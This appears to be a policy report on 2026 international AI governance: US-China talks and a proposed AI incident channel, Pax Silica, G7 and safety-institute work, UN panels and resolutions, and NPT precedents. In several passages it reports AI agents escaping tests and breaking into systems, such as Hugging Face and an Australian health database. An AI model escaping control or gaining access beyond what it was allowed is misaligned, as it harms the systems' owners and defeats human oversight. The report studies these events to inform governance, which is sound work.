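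The two governments published different accounts of the summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards for trade and investment, but doesn't mention AI. China's Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI. Trump said only that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

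Asia Society took the American silence as an early sign that Washington was less ready than Beijing, but the White House may just have wanted the summit judged on jobs and exports. Neither government had published an agenda, a list of participants or a full set of arrangements, and nothing on AI was operating yet.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, after the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In about eight hours of talks, they discussed a system for their countries to notify each other of AI incidents. The American proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

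Such a channel is meant to keep governments from blaming the wrong party for an incident. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese power grid. It may look to Chinese engineers just like an attack by the US military, and Beijing could retaliate. A quick message from Washington might prevent that, but only if Beijing believes it. A government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to call it an accident, so Beijing can't rely on the claim alone. The channel therefore works best when the sender includes evidence that is hard to fake, such as the agent's logs.

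Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The presidents agreed to the channel and a regular dialogue. The White House published its account late on the final evening, and HKCNA's *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026) gave the Chinese wording the next day.

**The September 2026 outcomes on AI, as each side published them**

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
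| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

The two texts are the same in substance, and their shared purpose is worded similarly enough to suggest that officials agreed on it line by line. The name differs because Trump had just renamed the technology. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using its own.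 Since Washington uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, the two texts probably cover the same incidents.

Both sides left the working details open. The White House text does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government accepted any limit on its developers. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is".

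CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts there saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the Shenzhen meeting in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected it to advance the dialogue, and expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the alert mechanism was still not operating in the week of the summit.

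Three days before Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Washington tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing warned of countermeasures. The meeting lasted about an hour. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. In its account of the meeting, China also announced an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The White House had not released its own account when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared the next day.

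Bessent announced the new result on CNBC after he returned home. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the remarks.

His two descriptions imply different rules. A ship's defences, for example, may have to shoot down an incoming missile within seconds, without waiting for an officer. A rule on "any" military decision would forbid that, but one on "major" actions might allow it. Xi's published words were more general than either version and didn't single out military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work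 or be monitored. Still, even the narrow version goes further than Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons.

It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November took place. The presidents discussed AI, and Bessent and the US trade representative met He Lifeng before the summit, so either government could count one of those conversations as the exchange. But when Bessent listed the trip's achievements in an interview, he spoke of the military understanding. Neither AsiaOne's report of the interview nor TechRadar's later account mentions a session of the Dialogue, a working channel or an exchange of testing methods.

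China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which the presidents had created in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The lack of a similar announcement for AI suggests that officials held no formal session on it, although they may have met without publicity. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

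**What the talks had produced by the end of November 2026**

| Step | Agreed | Left undefined | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Interest in further talks | Shared rules or projects | One meeting, then a freeze |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | AI's role in the steps before a decision | A statement of principle |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue, by China's account | Agenda and participants | Nothing on AI |
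| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | What counts as an incident, and what to report | Channel still not operating in mid-November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Which decisions, and how much involvement | No confirmed dialogue session |

### How much the channel could achieve

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this competition complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

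The record since September mostly supports him. In November, the two governments added a principle about weapons but announced no limits on training or release. But competition over capability doesn't explain why even the alert mechanism was slow to start, since deciding whom to call wouldn't put either side behind.

The missing definition may explain part of the delay. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-backed research institute in Beijing, has proposed that the two countries first agree on shared terms for the risks. That could matter because the American specialists who spoke to VOA would each draw the line in a different place.

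Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that the two countries notify each other whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The break-in at Hugging Face in July would probably meet Triolo's test, but it might fail Chan's. If Washington applied Chan's test and Beijing applied Triolo's, Beijing could conclude that Washington was hiding an incident that Washington sincerely believed it didn't have to report.

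*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a 2026 article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, argues that the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like, and that no such shared understanding exists for AI.

One objection to starting with definitions is that they take time, and another agent may escape before they are settled. The two governments could instead begin with a few cases that nobody disputes, such as an agent inside a nuclear command system, and extend the list later. Sisson thought both leaders should hear about an incident of that kind quickly. The governments could then use the channel for these cases while lawyers and engineers worked on the harder ones.

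The two governments would also need people who can apply a definition. As Triolo pointed out, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents so that it has the information to share. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

Asia Society describes the obstacle as a gap between expertise and authority. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most expertise in testing frontier models, but it cannot block a release, and companies work with it voluntarily. The White House forced out CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The Treasury has influence with the president but only a small staff for this work. In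 China, many agencies share responsibility for AI, but none has clear authority to assess the risks of frontier models.

Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods may run into trouble because the people who understand the tests can't commit their governments. MacCarthy and Schonander would pair senior officials with technical experts and keep the exchange modest, with nothing to negotiate. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University likewise called a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". A modest exchange is easier to achieve, but it postpones the question of restraint.

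Asia Society suspects that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest topic to start with, since neither government wants such knowledge to spread. China's safety framework lists these dangers, and the US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. Cyberattacks are a more sensitive topic, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and copying American models. But the incident channel will have to deal with them from the first day, because escaped agents have so far carried out cyberattacks.

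In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), R. David Edelman described the setting of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". In the two-rival game, mutual interest is enough for one side to give a warning that helps both, whatever the other side does, but a promise to stop training a model also requires trust or some way to check that it is kept.

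### The charge that two powers are writing everyone's rules

Other countries complain instead that talks between the two may work too well. The Tribune's article contrasts the two governments' private channel with the September call for mandatory testing of frontier models, which neither country's leader signed. It warns that a dialogue on strategic stability could grow into an effort to set rules for everyone else.

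So far, the agreed texts give little support to this fear. They provide for two governments to exchange views and report incidents to each other, and impose nothing on other states. Bessent's talk of rolling out American values to the world gives the fear somewhat more support. A working definition of an "incident" could also spread without anyone imposing it, because companies that had built their reporting around it would have little reason to adopt another.

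The pair can also fail other countries by leaving them out. With only a channel between Washington and Beijing, Australia would have had to rely on its alliance with the United States for a warning about the break-in at its government portal. A country without such an alliance might not be warned at all.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also held a three-way meeting in Shenzhen on the same day, and the Associated Press reported that it had unnerved countries that fear a world divided into spheres of influence. Russia gained a place in nuclear talks because of its arsenal. If capability decides who joins the AI talks, most countries will never qualify.

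The Tribune argues that competition between Washington and Beijing to sell their technology abroad limits how far they can act together against their customers and gives a large market like India some leverage. The paper urges India to use that leverage now, while "incident" and "capability threshold" still have no agreed meaning.

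## Small coalitions and United Nations forums

Governments outside the US–China talks have two main ways to influence rules on AI. They can join a small coalition, if its members admit them, or work through the United Nations, where every state already has a seat. A coalition can give its members goods or help that outsiders don't get. The UN mostly offers a voice and information, which states can have without conceding anything.

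### Pax Silica and what its members get

Seven states founded Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, on 12 December 2025. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) names them as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven, perhaps because it includes governments that attended without signing. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also lists the Netherlands, which did not sign until June 2026.

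India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined early in 2026. At a summit in Washington that June, American officials announced nine more signatories, according to Free Press Journal's *US Launches Pax Silica Initiative To Strengthen Cooperation In AI*. They were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the coalition, used the same summit to show what members could gain. He announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed valuable AI hardware through customs, starting in Panama. Officials verify the cargo, software assesses the risk, and trusted shipments are then cleared in advance. The United States put $50 million of foreign aid into the scheme. Helberg also announced a training programme in advanced manufacturing with Stanford University, and pointed to a new economic zone in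 the Philippines as the first of several he hoped for in partner countries.

Pax Pass is close to what economists call a club good, because members can all enjoy it while excluding others. Such rewards could help close the gap of 2.5 that kept outsiders from joining in the ten-state example. But Pax Silica does not make its rewards conditional on restraint. Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration there that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

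The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 expands the coalition's work on security. VOA reported that its signatories agreed on which technologies and infrastructure to protect, and said they would work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. According to the text published by Tulsa Today, they also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, secure supply chain hubs, and "SI security and resilience". Only the last is closely related to the safety of frontier models, and the signatories set no limit on training or release.

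The ten states that signed in San Francisco were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. None of the nine states that signed up in June was among them. This could be because a more demanding text attracts fewer members, or because of timing, since three of the nine planned to sign within days.

Some governments may have joined mainly because they feared being left outside. Carnegie Endowment noted that some commentators had called Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain. A large buyer of chips, such as India, would rather be inside such a club than depend on its members' goodwill. ASML's machines give the European Union something to bargain with, but according to the Elcano analysis, the lack of a cohesive European semiconductor policy weakens its position. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica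 declaration* (2026) gives the reasons for joining as secure supply chains, better coordination with partners and new opportunities for European business.

Pax Silica could still matter to a future framework on frontier AI because its members include makers of advanced chips and states that host data centres. If they ever agreed on a limit, officials who already check cargo and look for smuggled chips could help enforce it against a hold-out. But the coalition's leader has recruited them by arguing against such limits.

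### The G7 and the safety institutes

The G7 is a group of seven wealthy democracies (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) that also invites the European Union. Its members began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. By 30 October they had published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The seven governments already met throughout the year and were able to agree on the texts in about five months.

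They then looked for supporters. In May 2024, Japan launched a Friends Group with 49 countries and regions that backed the process. In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting system in which developers describe how they follow the code. The process grew quickly, but the newcomers, which did not include China, endorsed a text that seven governments had already finished.

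Even G7 members cannot count on the group for access to advanced AI. Ghana News Agency's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026) reports that the US government directed Anthropic to restrict foreign access to some of its most advanced models shortly before the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026. France had been a member for half a century, but President Emmanuel Macron still had to ask the US to share its technology, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. The article also reports that Macron urged the democracies to cooperate on regulation, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman told the same meeting that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails. Macron closed the summit with another call for international rules.

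The network of national AI safety institutes is more technical. It grew out of the leaders' meeting in Seoul and held its first session in San Francisco in November 2024. The founders were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The network was small from the start because, to join, a government needed a public body that could test AI models, or at least plans for one.

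A coalition of national AI testing institutes helps its members make their results comparable, which none of them can do alone. Suppose two institutes test the same model for its ability to assist a hacker, but one gives it ten attempts at each task and the other gives it one. The first may report that the model is dangerous and the second that it is harmless. An international threshold for severe risk would then mean something different in each country.

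The institutes addressed this in their first joint exercise by each testing Llama 3.1 and comparing results. Meta had released the weights, so no institute depended on a company for access. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents. *GT-HarmBench* treats this kind of standard-setting as a coordination problem, and nobody gives up a lead by taking part.

In December 2025, the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The Trump administration had already removed the word from the name of its own institute, CAISI, so the change probably made it easier for the United States to stay. But an institute can share only what its government allows. If officials did tell CAISI in June 2026 to pause publishing its evaluations, its partners lost much of what they had joined the network to get.

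### China's offer

China has courted countries that these groups mostly passed over. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The Chinese government said the organisation would deepen cooperation on innovation, help developing countries build their own AI capacity, and bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November.

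A country can benefit from such an offer without a chip factory or a testing institute, because it can use training, equipment, and the models that Chinese developers let anyone download. Beijing already knew there was demand. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution that called for helping developing countries gain access to AI, with support from 140 states, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

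China would benefit too, because a government that trains its engineers on Chinese models and adopts Chinese technical standards will find it hard to switch later. Bessent's plan for spreading American practices abroad is similar. Both powers want to supply the rest of the world, but neither has offered to restrain its own developers.

### How the UN reached consensus

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an advisory body to the UN secretary-general looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and the G7's work. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none.

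The count of 118 states is the best-known figure on exclusion from AI governance, but it is out of date. It implies that the other 75 of the UN's 193 members had joined at least one initiative. Since 90 states later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, at least about 15 of the 118 must have done so. The count also left out the UN's own work, such as the ethical principles that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. Still, the exclusion was real, because the excluded states had no hand in drafting the texts about the most capable models.

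Many of those states were also wary of the subject. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation worked on the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 UN agreement on digital technology and AI. She told Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that wording on AI safety had met "quite a fair bit of pushback". Some developing countries suspected that rich ones would use safety to justify denying them the technology. They compared it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons.

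The negotiators, led by Sweden and Zambia, got around this with a trade. States that worried about risk got a commitment to create an international scientific panel. Those more concerned with access were promised help with skills, computing and development, along with a global dialogue in which they would participate fully. The negotiators put off the hardest questions, so the compact didn't settle how the panel or the dialogue would work, and it didn't cover military AI.

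Being part of a larger package also helped the compact get adopted. It was an annex to the Pact for the Future, which also dealt with peace, finance and Security Council reform. A government that disliked a paragraph on AI would have had to hold up the whole pact to block it.

On the day the UN General Assembly was due to adopt the Pact for the Future, Russia and six other states proposed an amendment against UN interference in matters of domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the whole pact without a vote. A text can therefore pass by consensus at the UN without every state agreeing to it, as long as none insists on a vote.

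Settling the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue took another eleven months. When the Assembly adopted them in August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of developing countries), stressed fair access and said the group had shown "considerable flexibility". Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the panel's scientific independence and the role of people outside government in the dialogue. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records both speeches.

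**United Nations texts on AI, 2024–2026**

| Date | Text | Who led | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | United States | Adopted without a vote, over 120 co-sponsors |
| July 2024 | Resolution on helping countries build AI abilities | China | Adopted, with 140 states in support |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Sweden and Zambia | Adopted without a vote |
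| August 2025 | Terms of the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Spain and Costa Rica | Adopted by consensus |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | UN secretary-general | Approved, with the United States and Paraguay against |
| November 2026 | Resolution in support of the panel and dialogue | Russia | Approved in committee, 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions |

The American position changed most over this period. In March 2024, the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). In August 2025, under Trump, it let the terms of the UN's scientific panel on AI pass by consensus. Six months later, it cast one of two votes against the panel's members, but the panel went ahead, according to Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes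 'No'* (2026).

### What the panel and the dialogue can do

The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. No more than two can share a nationality, so the United States and China have at most four seats, a tenth of the total, despite their dominance in computing power. A panel like this can have some credibility worldwide, but it cannot commit the two most important governments to action.

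In September 2026, the panel published a brief on AI agents and the loss of human control, which included an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Governments with no testing institute could use it to learn what had happened without relying on Washington or OpenAI. An account of the danger written by a third party could be useful to both rivals in a stag hunt.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments attend to talk and look for common ground, and attending places no obligations on them.

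Interest in AI has grown. In the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Dwan also thought that governments were starting to agree on the need to discuss safety, which had been contentious only two years before.

Turning this interest into binding rules at the UN is much harder. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane weapons. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. In November 2026, they postponed regulating AI weapons until 2028, according to the Russian site 72news (2026).

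The Security Council can bind every state. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI. France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject falls within the Council's mandate because AI makes dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios repeated the American warning against global governance at the meeting. The United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could impose limits on frontier AI only if both had already accepted them.

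### The Russian draft of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, voted on a Russian draft on support for the panel and the dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among the 79 states that voted in favour, according to the Russian outlet Nakanune (2026).

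The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout a system's life. It opposes concentrating AI in a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. It does not cover military uses.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said the supporters wanted a digital future without "a handful of states and corporations" dictating to them. He accused Western countries of finding pretexts to delay decisions, above all on sharing technology and development aid. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported his remarks in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). He gave only his own view of the opponents' case, so his account is a poor guide to their reasons.

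Only two states had opposed the panel's members in February, so hostility to the panel can't explain most of the 57 votes against a draft resolution supporting it. The opponents must have disliked something in the draft, or its sponsor. The panel already had its mandate, so it didn't need another resolution, and many Western governments avoid giving Russia a diplomatic success while it is at war in Ukraine. The wording on sharing technology may also have lost votes.

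Chumakov also claimed that most delegations rejected the opponents' arguments. The draft won 79 votes, 58% of those cast for or against, which is enough in a committee. But those 79 states make up 41% of the UN's members, and 99 others opposed the draft or abstained. The full Assembly was due to take it up in December.

The draft attracted fewer supporters than the American and Chinese resolutions of 2024, which each had well over a hundred. All three used similar language about development, so the difference probably depends more on who proposed the text, and when, than on what most states want from AI.

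### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two months earlier, on 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a one-page appeal at UN headquarters in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and the first 22 names.

The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional bodies to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get expert advice and trusted evaluations. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

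The last demand is the most ambitious and the least definite. Hindustan Times pointed out that the signatories had neither created an agency nor specified the thresholds. They also didn't say what the states would do once they met. If a test showed that a new model could run a cyberattack on a national power grid without human help, the institution could summon every government within days. But unless the governments had already agreed on a response, such as delaying the release, the developer could carry on while they debated.

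Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union both helped to found that agency in 1957, but Støre's group lacks the United States and China, neither of which signed the Call.

The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. (Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later.) The list is unusually mixed, with Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain alongside Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Türkiye had stayed out of the New Delhi Declaration. Australia had its own recent reason to sign. Two days later, its prime minister disclosed that an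 OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Britain, France, Japan and India were missing too. Britain and France probably weren't opposed. Macron launched a rival appeal, the Paris Call, seven weeks later, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in the week of the launch that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. Both may have preferred to lead their own initiative. The G20 would at least bring the United States, China and India together, though Washington has asked it not to govern AI.

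China's absence is harder to explain, because the Call would place the new institution within the UN, where China says it wants such rules. China may have been reluctant to endorse verification before knowing who would inspect what, or to join a list headed by two NATO members.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objected that a global accord would take years to negotiate and that companies could carry on unhindered in the meantime. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws and threaten executives with prison, cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports. This could work faster against American developers, most of which sell in Europe. It would do little about a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home, so it can complement an international agreement but not replace one.

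UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch. In November, he appealed for a global framework by 2027. The dialogue's May 2027 session would be a natural place to begin, but states needed almost a year just to agree on how the dialogue would work.

### Do small groups grow or turn into blocs?

People who favour small groups often argue that starting small is the fastest way to reach a wide agreement. A few willing states settle the rules, show that they work, and let others in later. Richard Baldwin (1993), in *A Domino Theory of Regionalism*, explained how this can happen in trade. When some countries lower tariffs among themselves, exporters outside lose sales and press their own government to join. Each new member enlarges the market inside, so the countries still outside lose more by staying out and have more reason to join.

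The Financial Action Task Force is a good precedent from outside trade. The G7 set it up in 1989, with 16 members, to fight money laundering. It wrote standards and later began naming countries that fell short of them, which made it harder for those countries' banks to do business abroad. Russia joined in 2003 and China in 2007, and more than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to the standards. A group of Western powers brought in its rivals by combining standards that they could meet with consequences for ignoring them.

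The opposite fear is that small coalitions become rival blocs. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union and other communist states. CoCom could add more allies, but it could not admit the Soviet Union because the Soviet Union was the main target of its restrictions. Russia joined a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, only after the Cold War had ended and CoCom's members had dissolved it.

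Pax Silica has grown much as Baldwin described, from seven members to at least 19 in about six months. But it has more in common with CoCom than with the Task Force. The State Department said at the start that it did not mean to isolate any one country, yet the Atlantic Council describes Pax Silica's aim as competing with China. At the June summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau praised the members' combined abilities as something "no command economy can match alone". Adding members will do little to bring China under common rules if their shared purpose is to depend less on China.

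So far, though, the members haven't behaved as a bloc. India and Qatar voted for the Russian draft nine days after they signed the San Francisco Declaration. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates signed both that declaration and the Call for Control, and Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan belong to Pax Silica and signed the Call as well. They joined an American coalition that plays down regulation and, in the same year, asked for mandatory tests and a new international institution. Governments haven't had to choose between these groups, and the 42 abstentions in November suggest that many would rather not choose.

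This may not last, because a member can easily belong to several groups only while none of them requires much. If Washington made access to chips conditional on rejecting Chinese models, or Beijing made access to its technology conditional on rejecting American models, states such as India and the Emirates would have to give up some of one country's technology to keep the other's.

The institutes' network seems better placed to include China eventually, since a shared testing method remains just as useful when a rival uses it. Its members could also share their results without admitting new members. When the Scientific Panel's brief came out in September, Guterres encouraged AI safety institutes and frontier developers to contribute to the panel's work, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). A finding by the British or Japanese institute could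 then reach Beijing through a body that China has supported, even if China never joined the network.

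## How hold-outs were brought into three earlier treaties

Nearly every state now belongs to three treaties that some of the most important parties at first refused to join. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. People who propose agreements on frontier AI often use such treaties as models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a category of writing that uses nuclear agreements in this way.

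### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1964, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons. *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2019) lists the states that seemed technically able to follow within ten years, including American allies such as West Germany, Italy and Japan, the armed neutrals Sweden and Switzerland, and states in regional conflicts such as India. Both superpowers wanted to stop these states from getting nuclear weapons. The United States feared that a nuclear-armed ally could drag it into a war it couldn't control, and the Soviet Union realised after the Chinese test that it might soon have several nuclear powers on its borders.

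The United States and the Soviet Union first had to settle their own dispute. The United States was planning a nuclear-armed NATO fleet, the Multilateral Force, and the Soviet Union opposed anything that would bring West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, dates their agreement on this issue to 1964–1966.

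Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a nuclear power may not hand its nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. That ruled out a jointly owned nuclear fleet, but the United States could still keep its own bombs in West Germany as long as it controlled them. In a study of the negotiations, Alberque (2017) concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union worded the text together to be compatible with NATO's arrangements. The two governments presented identical drafts in Geneva in August 1967.

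The other states now had to decide whether to give up the option of having nuclear weapons while five states kept it. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), contains several concessions to them. Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and ending the arms race.

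Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the first term to 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. A government that doubted the nuclear powers' good faith could therefore join without permanently giving up the option of building nuclear weapons, and it kept some leverage over those powers until the decision was due. In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

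The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other signatories had ratified it. West Germany and Japan had signed by then, but didn't ratify until 1975 and 1976, respectively. Part of their objection was commercial. Both had growing civilian nuclear industries, and they feared that foreign inspectors would pass trade secrets to competitors in the nuclear powers, which the treaty exempted from inspection.

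President Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the same inspections. The treaty also left the details of inspection to later agreements between the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and each state or group of states. West Germany and its neighbours used this freedom to arrange for Euratom, the European Community's nuclear authority, to share the inspection work. Japan then sought comparable treatment.

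France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. Both could keep their arsenals, because the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and both had done so. This applied even to China, which had long condemned the treaty as a superpower monopoly. The end of the Cold War probably mattered more than anything in the text, since the terms had been open to both countries for over twenty years.

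India stayed out because of the same date. It first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons. Changing the definition would require a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear powers. Israel and Pakistan have never joined either.

For a long time, states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lost little trade by not joining. Members could sell them nuclear equipment if inspectors monitored its use, whereas non-nuclear members had to open all their civilian nuclear activities to inspection. The main supplier countries closed this gap in 1992 by asking outsiders to accept the same inspections as non-nuclear members. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India, the largest hold-out, which gained access to the trade without joining the treaty.

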